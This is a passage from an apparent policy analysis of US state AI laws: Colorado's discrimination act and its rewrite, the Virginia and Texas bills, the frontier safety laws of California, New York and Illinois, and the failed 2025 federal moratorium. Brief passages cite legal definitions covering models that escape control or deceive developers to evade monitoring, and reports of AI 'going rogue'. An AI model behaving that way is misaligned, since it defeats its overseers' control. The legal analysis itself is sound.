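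None of these is a preemption claim, but the suit led to a pause in enforcement of the act within three weeks. A magistrate judge approved the pause on April 27, after all sides had agreed to it. xAI and Weiser had already filed their own request for a pause, so the company's suit would probably have led to one without the Justice Department's involvement.

### The 2026 replacement

Legislators introduced a replacement, Senate Bill 26-189, on May 1, and Polis signed it on May 14. A Senate committee heard 23 witnesses on May 5, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary For SB26-189* (2026). Twelve supported the bill, ten wanted amendments, one was neutral and nobody opposed it. The supporters included the American Civil Liberties Union of Colorado, a disability rights coalition, the Colorado Technology Association and the state hospital association. The state chamber of commerce,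 a union local and Consumer Reports asked for amendments. The committee approved the bill 5 to 0.

The table compares the duties in the two acts, using the final text of Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* for the new one.

| Subject | 2024 act | 2026 act |
|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | AI that makes a consequential decision or is a substantial factor in one | Automated tools that use personal data and materially influence a consequential decision |
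| Areas covered | Eight | Seven; legal services drop out |
| Duty to prevent discrimination | Reasonable care by developers and deployers | None, though existing anti-discrimination law still applies |
| Developer's documentation | Statement about the system and material for impact assessments | Intended uses, types of training data, known limits, instructions and notice of major updates |
| Deployer's internal work | Risk management program, impact assessment and yearly review | Records kept for three years |
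| Notice that AI plays a part in a decision | Required | Required, but a prominent public notice is enough |
| After an unfavorable decision | Correction of data; human appeal if technically feasible | Explanation within 30 days; correction of data; human review if commercially reasonable |
| Reports of discrimination to the attorney general | Within 90 days | None |
| Enforcement | Attorney general only | Attorney general only; until 2030, companies usually get 60 days to fix a violation first |
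| Start date | February 1, 2026, later June 30, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |

The main loss under the 2026 act is the duty to look for discrimination. Under the 2024 act, the employer in the earlier example would have had to assess its ranking software and might have found that the software ranked mothers lower. Under the 2026 act, the employer has to tell a rejected applicant what part the software played and offer a human review where commercially reasonable. These steps may help the applicant with an error in her own file, but they won't reveal a pattern across thousands of applicants.

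The new act is stronger in some respects. It sets a 30-day deadline for explanations and voids contract clauses that shift the cost of a company's own discrimination onto its business partner. But it narrows the duties for particular industries. Holland & Knight (2026) points to accommodations for health care, insurance, credit and education that the 2024 act lacked or developed less fully. Most of the act's duties do not apply to hospitals covered by the federal health privacy law, except in employment decisions, which may help explain the hospital association's support. Enforcement may be limited, since the legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work needs 0.4 of a full-time employee.

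The order of events is some evidence that federal pressure caused the rewrite. When xAI sued, legislators had not introduced any bill that session to amend the act. They introduced one a week after the Justice Department joined the case, and it dropped the definition of algorithmic discrimination that both xAI and the department had challenged.

But Polis had objected to liability without intent in 2024, so he had his own reason to want that definition removed. The act was due to take effect in June, so legislators who wanted to change it first had to do so before their session ended in the second week of May. The Miami Herald reported in April that they were already preparing a rewrite when the department joined the suit. Once the judge had suspended enforcement, they had less need to hurry. The suits may have affected the wording and the final weeks of negotiation, but Colorado's leaders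 had been promising a revision for almost two years.

Federal criticism of the Colorado act continued after its repeal. Sequeira (2026) reports in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* that a federal proposal in July still singled out the law.

### When Colorado could enforce its new act

The agreed pause also covers the replacement. The order, reproduced in Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*, bars Weiser from acting on any violation that occurs up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction. xAI does not have to file that request until 28 days after Weiser adopts final rules. The protection is not expressly limited to xAI.

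Weiser must adopt rules by January 1, 2027, and has scheduled a hearing on them for October 26, 2026 (Mills, 2026, *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*). If he adopts them on the last permitted day, xAI can wait until January 29 to file. If the court then takes three months to rule, Colorado could not punish violations from before mid-May 2027, three years after Polis signed the original act.

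As of mid-November 2026, the docket showed no injunction request and no ruling on the constitutional claims. xAI will probably have to amend its complaint, because the provisions it attacked most strongly are gone. It could still argue that the new notice requirements compel speech, but a similar argument has had little success so far. A federal court in California refused to block the state's law on disclosing training data while xAI's challenge to it continues, and the company appealed.

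### Virginia's veto

Virginia's legislature passed House Bill 2094 in February 2025. It would have required developers of high-risk AI to disclose its risks and limits, and deployers to have a risk management plan or follow a recognized framework. Davis Polk's *Virginia governor vetoes AI bill targeting algorithmic discrimination* notes that observers considered the bill friendlier to business than Colorado's act.

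Governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed it anyway on March 24, 2025. His veto message cited the burden on small firms, the difficulty of applying a rigid law to a fast-changing industry, and the cost to AI developers, which National Law Review's *Virginia's Governor Vetos AI Bill* (2025) puts at nearly $30 million. He also pointed to steps Virginia had already taken on the state government's own use of AI, according to IAPP's *Virginia governor vetoes AI bill*. None of these reasons depends on Congress, and most would also apply to a federal law with the same duties.

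Frankfurt Kurnit's *Virginia Governor Vetoes High-Risk AI Bill* says the veto fits the Trump administration's preference for deregulation. That seems right, but a Republican governor can share the president's views without acting under federal pressure, and the House did not pass its moratorium until two months after the veto.

### The narrowing of the Texas act

Giovanni Capriglione, a Republican state representative, filed the first version of the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act (TRAIGA) in December 2024 as House Bill 1709. It resembled Colorado's law and would have required developers, distributors and deployers of high-risk systems to use reasonable care to avoid algorithmic discrimination. Littler's *Texas Joins Fray and Enacts AI Legislation* notes that the bill also covered discrimination based on political views.

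Technology companies and free-market groups attacked the bill, and on March 14, 2025, Capriglione filed a much narrower one, House Bill 149. It dropped many of the first bill's duties on private companies, as MultiState's *Texas AI Bill 2.0* (2025) explains. The House passed a revised version in April by 146 to 3, according to Transparency Coalition's *Revised version of Texas TRAIGA passes House, heads to Senate* (2025). The Texas Tribune's *Texas lawmakers push to regulate AI in government and the tech industry* (2025) reports that Senator Charles Schwertner, the bill's Senate sponsor, told a committee it would allow innovation while protecting people from potential harm.

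The final Texas act bans developing or deploying AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, and unequal results alone do not prove intent. An employer whose software unintentionally ranks mothers lower would not violate it. K&L Gates' *Pared Back Version of the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act Signed* (2025) finds this intent requirement consistent with Executive Order 14281, which directs federal agencies to move away from disparate-impact liability. But that order, which President Trump signed in April, and Congress's proposed moratorium both came too late to explain why Capriglione dropped most of the private-sector duties. The moratorium was still before the Senate when Governor Greg Abbott signed the act on June 22, 2025, so the threat of preemption did not stop Texas from legislating.

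### Connecticut's repeated attempts

Governor Lamont's veto threat ended Maroney's first attempt in 2024. The threat alone does not show whether Lamont objected to the bill's cost, its drafting or the idea of acting before Congress. Maroney's 2025 bill passed the Senate but never got a vote in the House.

The 2026 attempt succeeded with the help of Governor Lamont, who wrote the bill with Maroney and Attorney General William Tong, according to *Governor Lamont Signs Legislation Establishing Youth Online Safety Protections* (Office of Governor Ned Lamont, 2026), which announced the signing on June 2. The law covers more subjects than Colorado's, including chatbots, frontier developers and online platforms used by minors, but its rules on automated decisions are narrower and concentrate on employment. Marmor, Serafino and Sisto (2026), attorneys at Holland & Knight, explain that employers must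 make disclosures but don't have to conduct risk assessments, and that these duties apply to systems deployed from October 1, 2027.

Federal pressure may have influenced the wording of Connecticut's law. Marmor and colleagues write that the law avoids the term "algorithmic discrimination", which would make sense, since the Justice Department had attacked Colorado over it a few weeks earlier. But another law firm, Faegre Drinker (2026), says the law defines the term, with an exception for bias testing. Federal pressure still did not prevent Connecticut from passing the law. Lamont's change from opponent to co-author explains the outcome better, and it coincided with a bill that requires less of employers than the 2024 text did.

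### Grading the evidence for a federal cause

In the table, "strong" means someone who made or shaped the decision publicly gave the reason and the order of events fits it. "Partial" means only one of these is true, and "absent" means neither is. The grades may understate federal influence, because officials seldom admit to weakening a law under pressure from a lawsuit.

| Outcome | Federal standard or federal pressure | Best-supported other cause |
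|---|---|---|
| Colorado postpones its act, August 2025 | Partial: Polis wanted federal preemption, but the moratorium had just failed | Strong for cost and faulty drafting |
| Colorado replaces its act, May 2026 | Partial: the rewrite followed the suits, but its sponsors had promised it since 2024 | Strong for cost, faulty drafting and Polis's own views |
| Virginia vetoes its bill, March 2025 | Absent | Strong for cost and Youngkin's own views |
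| Texas narrows its bill, March 2025 | Absent | Partial for lobbying: the change followed the attacks on the first version |
| Connecticut fails twice, then passes a narrower law in 2026 | Partial: the 2026 law followed the federal attack on Colorado's | Strong for Lamont's opposition in 2024 |

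## Frontier model safety laws in California, New York and Illinois

Between September 2025 and July 2026, California, New York and Illinois enacted frontier model safety laws with largely the same definitions and duties. California's governor had vetoed a stricter bill in 2024. The three laws came much closer to a common state law than the bills on algorithmic discrimination, which failed to produce one even though they were identical.

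### SB 1047 and the argument for waiting for Congress

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced Senate Bill 1047 in February 2024. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations at a cost of more than $100 million. Developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent critical harms, such as mass deaths from a weapon built with a model's help, and could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harms. They would also have needed a way to shut the model down and, from 2026, a yearly outside audit. The American Spectator's *Newsom Backtracks on AI Rules*, an opinion piece, notes that the bill also put duties on companies supplying the computing power, and calls its concepts vague enough to invite endless litigation.

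Some opponents, including OpenAI in an August 2024 letter to Wiener, argued that federal policy should govern frontier models, not a patchwork of state laws. Its rival Anthropic told Governor Gavin Newsom that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The case for waiting for Congress had some merit, because biological weapons and attacks on infrastructure are national problems and most government expertise on them is federal. But it depended on Congress acting, and more than two years later Congress has passed no frontier safety law.

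Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), he objected mainly that the bill set stringent standards based on model size without adequately considering whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. The R Street Institute quotes his demand that regulation rest on "empirical evidence and science". His veto message said that a California-only approach might well be warranted, especially if Congress did nothing. In announcing the veto, the Governor of California (2024) also pointed to a law he had just signed, which has the state's emergency office assess threats from generative AI to critical infrastructure.

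### What the three laws have in common

Newsom signed Wiener's next attempt, SB 53, exactly a year after the veto. It replaced the vetoed bill's duty to prevent harm with duties to publish and report. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) follow the same design. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) finds their transparency provisions substantially identical.

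The laws set a computing threshold and a revenue threshold. A frontier developer is anyone who trains a frontier model, meaning one above the computing threshold, which stays fixed as training methods improve. A large frontier developer also had more than $500 million in revenue the year before, counting its affiliates. A startup with $40 million in revenue that trained a frontier model would have to publish basic facts about it and report serious incidents, but it would not need a safety framework or, in Illinois, an audit.

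The duties concern catastrophic risk. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. A model that repeats information already available elsewhere does not count.

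Four main duties follow, though New York's law leaves out the last:

- A large developer must publish a frontier AI framework, which describes how it tests for dangerous capabilities, what it does when it finds them, how it protects unreleased model weights and who inside the company is responsible. It must review the framework every year and explain any material change within 30 days.
- Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new model. A large developer's report must also summarize its risk assessments and any part outsiders played in them.
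- Every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents to the state.
- Developers may not punish or gag employees who raise concerns about catastrophic risk. Large developers must also give them an anonymous way to do so inside the company.

A large developer chooses what to put in its own framework and is then legally required to follow it. Suppose one company promises in its framework to have outside experts test the safeguards before it releases any model that can help an amateur make a pathogen. Releasing such a model without the tests would break the law. A competitor that promises only to "consider" outside tests could legally release the same model untested.

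The incident reporting rules have a similar weakness. In the Illinois text, theft of model weights or loss of control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. If thieves copied a frontier model and prepared an attack with it, the developer would not have to report the theft until somebody was hurt. A model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring counts even without an injury, but only if it does so outside a test and in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the House draft of June 2026 dropped the requirement of actual harm but left out deception.

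The whistleblower protections are also narrow. Illinois's protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, although other staff keep their rights under the state's general whistleblower law. In California, an employee who sues can win only an injunction and attorneys' fees, according to Regulatory Oversight (2025).

### Where they differ

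The table compares the laws as they stood in December 2026, including New York's amendments.

| Subject | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | September 29, 2025 | December 2025; amended March 2026 | July 6, 2026 |
| In effect | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; frameworks and audits January 1, 2028 |
| Deadline for most incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
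| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Rulemaking | No general power to set minimum content; a state department recommends updates each year | Some power for the Department of Financial Services | No explicit power |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | None in the act | Yes |
| Outside audit | Not required | Not required | Every year |
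| Filing on ownership and contacts | Not required | Required | Required, with a fee |

Illinois's shorter deadline starts when a developer learns enough to reasonably believe an incident has occurred. The developer has 24 hours if someone faces imminent death or serious injury. The penalties are small for companies of this size. A first fine of $1 million is 0.2 percent of revenue for a developer just above the $500 million threshold, and a far smaller share for the largest developers. But a developer could face several fines at once, because the laws do not clearly cap the total for a continuing violation.

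Illinois's main addition is an audit requirement: starting in 2028, a large developer must hire a third party each year to check whether it has complied with the act's framework and reporting duties and whether its internal controls work. Neither the developer nor the auditor may hold a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make the auditor's payment depend on the result. The auditor gets access to unredacted documents, but the developer can require the auditor to read them on site without taking notes. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

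Two industry groups criticized the audit requirement. TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, told legislators that private auditors would be making "highly subjective determinations" without national standards (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). NetChoice (2026), a trade group, asked them to drop the audits and warned that compliance costs would burden startups most and drive frontier development out of Illinois. But the audits apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, and a company that moved its laboratory to another state would still have to file with Illinois if it offered its models there.

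TechNet's complaint is harder to dismiss, and Bullock makes a related point from the opposite side of the debate. Developers choose and pay their own auditors, so auditors may compete to be the least demanding, and Illinois has no explicit power to write rules to prevent this. Scott Wisor of Secure AI, an advocacy group that helped shape the bill, concedes that an auditor can confirm a company kept every promise in its framework even if its model is still dangerous.

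New York has more room to raise its standard because its financial regulator can write some rules. Bullock doubts that a state financial agency will regulate California software companies very rigorously. That may be too pessimistic, since the agency already supervises large banks, but nobody can test the prediction until the law takes effect.

### From introduction to effect

Legislators often put new text into an old bill, which complicates counting the months. Digital Policy Alert's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) including cybersecurity regulation was introduced* explains that SB 315 began in January 2025 as a technical change to a law on predatory loans. Its AI text dates from May 11, 2026. BillTrack50's *IL SB3312* dates an earlier Illinois bill with the same name, SB 3312, to February 3, 2026, which is a fairer starting point. The table gives both.

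| Bill | Starting point | Months to signature | Months to first duties | Months to last main duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | February 2024 | Vetoed after 8 | None | None |
| SB 53 | January 2025 | 9 | 12 | 12 |
| RAISE Act | March 2025 | 9 | 22 | 22 |
| SB 315, from the earlier bill | February 2026 | 5 | 11 | 23 |
| SB 315, from its AI text | May 2026 | 2 | 8 | 20 |

Illinois legislators acted quickly once the bill included AI language. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* records a Senate vote of 52 to 5 on May 21 and a House vote of 110 to 0 on May 27, sixteen days after that language appeared. Legislators could work from two enacted laws, and the two developers most active on the bill supported it.

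The wait before Illinois's audits begin offsets most of the time saved in passing the bill. The law first requires audits in 2028, two years after SB 1047 would have. The Daily Herald reports that legislators postponed the effective date from 2027 to 2028, although the final text delays only some duties. The extra year also gives Congress more time to intervene. If Congress passes a ceiling like the one in the June 2026 House draft before audits start in January 2028, they may never begin.

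### How the demand for one standard shaped the texts

The bill New York's legislature passed in June 2025 differed more from California's than the final law does. It covered models with computing costs above $100 million, and harms to at least 100 people. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) still gives those figures for New York. The bill would also have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign it if legislators amended it, and the amendments of March 2026 replaced much of the text with California's. They also removed the ban on risky releases and cut the fines to a tenth of their earlier level, but kept New York's 72-hour deadline.

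NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* adds that New York first passed an audit requirement similar to Illinois's, but negotiators quietly removed it after months of talks heavily influenced by industry. Hochul presented the resulting law as a common benchmark for the leading technology states while the federal government lagged behind.

Industry asked for the same thing in Illinois. Schweikert reports in *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances* that legislators sought a "de facto" national standard at the urging of industry lobbyists. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, calls this strategy reverse federalism. In a Politico interview reproduced by Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, he described it as getting big states to "mirror each other" while Congress is deadlocked. Illinois legislators estimate that California, New York and Illinois together have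 about 40 percent of the American AI market and 20 percent of the population.

Uniformity is also the reason Illinois's act defers to federal standards. The state's emergency management agency must list any federal law, regulation or guidance document that has incident reporting rules at least substantially equivalent to Illinois's, addresses catastrophic risk in equivalent ways, and requires equivalent outside audits. A developer can then declare that it will follow a listed standard instead, and Illinois will treat it as complying with the state act to the extent that it meets that standard. If the developer falls short of the federal standard, it violates Illinois law.

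The clause gives companies much of what they want from preemption without letting a weaker federal rule displace the state's. If Congress required frameworks and incident reports but no audits, the clause would not apply, and developers would still have to meet all of Illinois's requirements. Illinois would drop a federal standard from its list if the standard later became too weak. However, if Congress barred states from setting stricter requirements than the federal ones, that law would override the clause.

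The Illinois act makes regulation of frontier models an exclusive power of the state, so Chicago may not add a rule of its own. Legislators who resist federal preemption evidently see the appeal of a single rule within their own state.

### Where the developers stood

OpenAI's position changed the most. It opposed SB 1047 and then, according to *Gavin Newsom signs first-in-nation AI safety law* (2025), lobbied against SB 53 alongside Meta. Gizmodo reports that OpenAI eventually endorsed SB 53. It later supported SB 315, including the bill's audit provisions. Caitlin Niedermeyer of OpenAI told an Illinois Senate committee in April 2026 that the federal government was still best placed to lead, but that aligned state laws could set a national direction.

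That spring OpenAI also backed Illinois's SB 3444, which would have shielded frontier developers from liability if a model killed or seriously injured 100 or more people or did more than $1 billion in property damage. Anthropic called the bill a "get-out-of-jail-free card", according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI's support for the publication and audit rules in SB 315 therefore doesn't show that it had come to favor strict rules in general.

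Anthropic has been more consistent. It gave SB 1047 qualified support, endorsed SB 53 and backed SB 315, which its head of state relations called "a new standard" for state and federal lawmakers to consider, IAPP reports. The Daily Herald lists Anthropic, Senate Republicans, Secure AI and the state's emergency agency among those whose concerns led to amendments to SB 315 on auditors' qualifications, the contents of audits and the protection of proprietary information.

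Other companies have taken less visible positions or worked through trade groups. Google, xAI and Meta did not immediately comment when the Illinois House passed SB 315, according to a news report reposted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. The trade groups NetChoice, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and Chamber of Progress opposed the bill. The industry also fiercely opposed the RAISE Act in 2025, according to Transformer's *The AI midterms have already begun*.

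The state laws have given companies a new reason to call for a federal law. Transformer reports that within weeks of SB 53's signing, the Software & Information Industry Association said the law meant Congress should advance a unified national framework. In June 2026, OpenAI published a blueprint, analyzed by the Institute for Security and Technology, for writing the main state provisions into federal law. Companies may therefore see the text these laws share as a draft of the federal act they want, and they can support it while still wanting Congress to preempt state laws later.

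### Did the threat of preemption weaken the laws?

The three states reached a common design without a federal statute. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the result a de facto national compliance standard, and the GW Regulatory Studies Center thinks the states coordinated it deliberately. This agreement is strong evidence against the claim that only Congress can produce consistent rules.

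The three states' agreement on frontier models is weaker evidence that states can agree on rules for other kinds of AI. Only a few companies meet the frontier thresholds, and two of the most prominent supported a common text. The discrimination bills covered far more companies, and parts of the industry opposed them even when the versions were identical. The agreement on frontier models is also voluntary, so any of the three legislatures can depart from it next year.

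The duties became weaker as the legislation developed. Neither SB 53 nor the amended RAISE Act requires a developer to withhold a dangerous model. In *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, Winshell (2025) writes that California traded away safety and liability provisions after lobbying by the technology industry.

Federal preemption explains little of California's retreat. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 almost eight months before the House passed its moratorium. Wiener strengthened SB 53 by adding the frameworks and incident reports on July 9, 2025, eight days after the Senate removed the moratorium. He said the changes were based on recommendations that an expert panel convened by Newsom had published three weeks earlier, though he may have waited for the Senate vote.

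The evidence for a federal cause is stronger in New York. Hochul signed the act little more than a week after President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, and the weaker text followed in March. But the industry had been negotiating for months before the order, and the amendments copied California's law, as the companies had been asking. The order may have given the companies more leverage, but it probably did not prompt their request.

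Illinois passed its law with Republican votes and restored the audit requirement that New York had dropped. Levi and colleagues note that it acted despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state laws on AI developers. This is hard to reconcile with the theory that preemption drove the states toward weaker duties.

The demand for uniformity seems to have limited the duties in these laws more than the threat of preemption did. Once California had a law, companies could ask every other state to match it, and a stricter clause could look like an obstacle to a national standard. Lehane (2026), in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, lists the elements that states should share and warns that adding to them risks "policy creep" and a patchwork. He also says states should not conduct highly technical reviews or manage major national security risks. If states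 follow this advice, they will be limiting their laws in ways that Congress has never required.

But that ceiling has risen, and Lehane's list now includes independent audits, which neither California nor New York requires. In September 2026, Newsom signed SB 813, which sets up a voluntary system of independent verification organizations (IVOs), outside bodies that assess AI systems and models. AB 1405, signed the same day, creates a registry of AI auditors and, from 2029, bars anyone not on it from carrying out audits required by state law. OpenAI supported both bills. The Business Software Alliance opposed them, warning that they would create a California-only regime while national and international standards were still developing.

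Nine days later, Newsom went further without the legislature by ordering state agencies to develop AI safety regulations (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). LAist's article of the same title (2026) links the order to alarm over incidents of AI systems going rogue and says it revives parts of the bill he vetoed. It suggests that the incidents affected Newsom more than the prospect of preemption did.

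### Compliance and enforcement so far

Only SB 53 has been in force long enough to show how developers comply. Large developers have published frameworks of varying quality. Bullock reports that xAI complies by publishing what he calls a barebones framework, which describes its handling of risk briefly and in general terms. Elon Musk, xAI's founder, had publicly supported the much stricter SB 1047. Bullock thinks California has no realistic way to make xAI provide as much detail as its competitors do.

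The public learns least about the companies that choose to write least, which is a serious defect in a transparency law. A short framework also contains fewer promises that a company can break, so SB 53 gives developers a reason to be vague. Bullock still defends the law's lack of detailed requirements, arguing that a more detailed statute might have locked in poor safety practices, and that a company with a thin framework must at least publish it, which lets critics compare it with others.

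In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, made the first public accusation under SB 53, alleging that OpenAI, which had made more detailed safety commitments, broke them by releasing the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. The group argued that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rules before the release. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, told Fortune (2026) that the possible violation was especially embarrassing "given how low the floor SB 53 sets is". OpenAI told Nolan (2026) that it was confident it complied.

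California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has not announced any penalties under SB 53. His office's only comment on the OpenAI complaint was that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws. The office has been hiring AI experts for a new oversight program, according to The Star's *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026), and Bonta has warned against giving Congress exclusive authority over AI because of its record of gridlock.

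Bonta had opened an investigation into OpenAI by early September 2026 over a breach at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that he said he was watching the industry's compliance with state laws on consumer protection, antitrust, data security, privacy and civil rights, a list that does not include SB 53. Most of those laws are generally applicable, so Bonta could probably still use them if a federal act displaced only frontier safety laws.

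## The attempts in 2025 to ban state AI laws

In May 2025, four months before California enacted SB 53, the House of Representatives voted to stop states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. The Senate revised this moratorium several times and removed it on July 1. House Republican leaders tried again in November through the annual defense bill and failed.

### The ten-year ban in the House

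The moratorium was one section of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, President Trump's package of tax and spending cuts. Inside Global Tech reports that the House Energy and Commerce Committee approved the moratorium 29 to 24 on May 14, after rejecting a Democratic amendment to remove it. The full House passed the bill 215 to 214 on May 22, according to IAPP.

The proposed ban, reproduced in AGORA's *One Big Beautiful Bill Act 2025, Section 43201* (2025), would have barred state and local governments for ten years from enforcing laws "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems that had entered interstate commerce. States could still have passed such laws, but the Senate Commerce Committee's *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws* predicted that they probably wouldn't if they could not enforce them.

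The words "otherwise regulating" covered even rules that don't restrict what a company can build or sell. For example, Utah requires certain businesses to tell consumers when they are dealing with generative AI, which regulates AI systems without limiting them. The definition of an automated decision system was broader still. It included any process based on statistics or data analytics that produces a score, classification or recommendation and materially influences a human decision, so it would cover an ordinary credit score.

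The Senate Commerce Committee's *Ranking Member Cantwell Says Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment Does Nothing* lists laws that Senator Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, said were at risk. They include Colorado's 2024 act, bans on rent-setting software in San Francisco, Philadelphia and Minneapolis, and the right to opt out of automated profiling in 17 states. These examples fit the moratorium's text well. Her claim about a 1981 Arkansas law on automated telemarketing calls is more doubtful, because a machine that dials numbers and plays a recording doesn't obviously score or recommend anything.

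The House text exempted provisions that carry a criminal penalty. Under the ban, Washington State could not have enforced the right it gives political candidates to sue over undisclosed deepfakes, but it could have avoided this by making the same conduct a crime. The exemption would therefore have given states a reason to criminalize conduct, even though the ban was meant to lighten regulation.

Another exception covered laws meant to ease the adoption of AI, so long as they imposed no special burdens on it. The House text mentioned generally applicable laws only as part of this exception, although Bullock reads the moratorium as sparing them too. Read literally, the text did not protect a fraud statute, because legislatures did not pass fraud statutes to ease the adoption of AI. A state would have had to argue instead that its fraud statute did not regulate AI.

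### Why Republicans used a budget bill

Most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to end debate, so 41 senators can block a bill by filibuster. Republicans held 53 seats in 2025 and would have needed seven Democrats. Budget reconciliation, a special procedure for taxes and spending, requires only a simple majority. As R Street's *Limits of Budget Reconciliation Under the Byrd Rule’s “Merely Incidental” Test* explains, this lower threshold tempts every Senate majority to put as much of its program as possible into a reconciliation bill.

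The Byrd rule exists to prevent that. Under its main test, a provision fails if its effects on spending or revenue are "merely incidental" to its other effects (Gould, 2024). A senator can object to a passage, and if the objection succeeds, the passage is removed and the rest of the bill proceeds. Overriding the rule takes 60 votes. In practice, senators rely on the advice of the parliamentarian, a nonpartisan official.

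The House ban fit this test badly. The same section gave the Commerce Department $500 million to modernize federal computer systems, but the ban would have worked just as well without the money. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, who chaired the Commerce Committee, therefore attached it to BEAD broadband grants. The moratorium went through five main versions:

| Version | Length | States bound | Main change |
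|---|---|---|---|
| House, May 22 | 10 years | All | None; the original ban |
| Senate, June 5 | 10 years | All | Moves the ban into the BEAD statute; drops the exception for criminal penalties |
| Senate, June 25 | 10 years | Those awarded BEAD money after enactment | Renames the ban a "temporary pause" and ties it more closely to grants |
| Senate, June 27 | 10 years | Those taking part of $500 million in new grants, according to its sponsors | Rewords the funding condition |
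| Blackburn and Cruz, June 29 | 5 years | As on June 27 | Names exempt laws, but only if they do not burden AI too much |

The June 5 version of the ban was a funding condition mostly in name. *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*, a critical history by the Center for American Progress, finds that the ban would have bound every state, including those that accepted no new money.

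The June 25 version started a dispute over how much money was at stake. Cruz's committee said a state that declined the new $500 million "does not have to adhere to any of these conditions", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz Revises AI Moratorium, Claims it Doesn’t Target BEAD Funding*. But the text applied to money available under "this section", which governs all $42.45 billion of BEAD. It also let federal officials cancel a state's existing award for noncompliance and re-award the money with the ban attached. Cantwell's *Impacts of Section 0012 AI Moratorium Provisions on BEAD Funding* gives the example of Utah, which might have had to stop enforcing its disclosure law to keep $317 million it had already been promised.

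Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick made it harder to believe that the program was voluntary for states. In *The Senate’s AI Pause May Take Billions in State Broadband Funds Hostage* (2025), the Center for American Progress quotes him as saying that the bill "ends the chaos of 50 different state laws", which a program that states could freely decline would not do. The parliamentarian, who had already cleared the provision once, reopened her review. By June 27 she had decided that it could stay only if its conditions applied to the new $500 million alone, according to Axios' *Senate parliamentarian approves revised state AI pause* (2025).

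That decision left supporters with little leverage over the states. Divided equally, $500 million comes to $10 million per state, and California was very unlikely to suspend its AI laws for that amount. The states with the strictest laws could have turned the money down, and much of the variation between state laws would have remained. A ban strong enough to create one national standard would probably have broken the Byrd rule, so by using a procedure that needed no Democratic votes, Republicans had largely given up the uniformity they wanted.

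Courts might still have enforced the ban. Arnold and Bullock (2025) argue in *Two Byrd Rule Problems With the AI Moratorium* that the text did not make loss of funding the only penalty, so an AI company could probably have sued to block a state law. They consider this another violation of the Byrd rule, because a company's right to sue is not a condition of a grant to a state.

### The five-year compromise and the 99-1 vote

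Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, objected that the ban would undo state laws protecting children and musicians, including her state's ELVIS Act. On June 29, she and Cruz agreed to cut the pause to five years and to list several kinds of state law as exempt, including those on child online safety, child sexual abuse material and the use of a person's voice or likeness.

The exemptions covered only laws that addressed AI without placing an "undue or disproportionate burden" on it. *The AI Moratorium* (Arnold and Bullock, 2025), an analysis published the same evening, concluded that the compromise probably failed to protect the laws Blackburn cared about. The ELVIS Act falls almost entirely on AI companies, so its burden on AI is arguably disproportionate, and companies could at least have asked a court to decide.

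Blackburn abandoned the deal the next day. She said that until Congress passed laws such as the Kids Online Safety Act and a privacy framework, "we can't block states from making laws that protect their citizens". She and Cantwell offered an amendment whose entire operative text was "Strike section 40012." The Senate adopted it 99 to 1 after 4 a.m. on July 1. *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* (Brown and O'Brien, 2025) reports that Cruz himself voted to remove the provision and that only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted to keep it.

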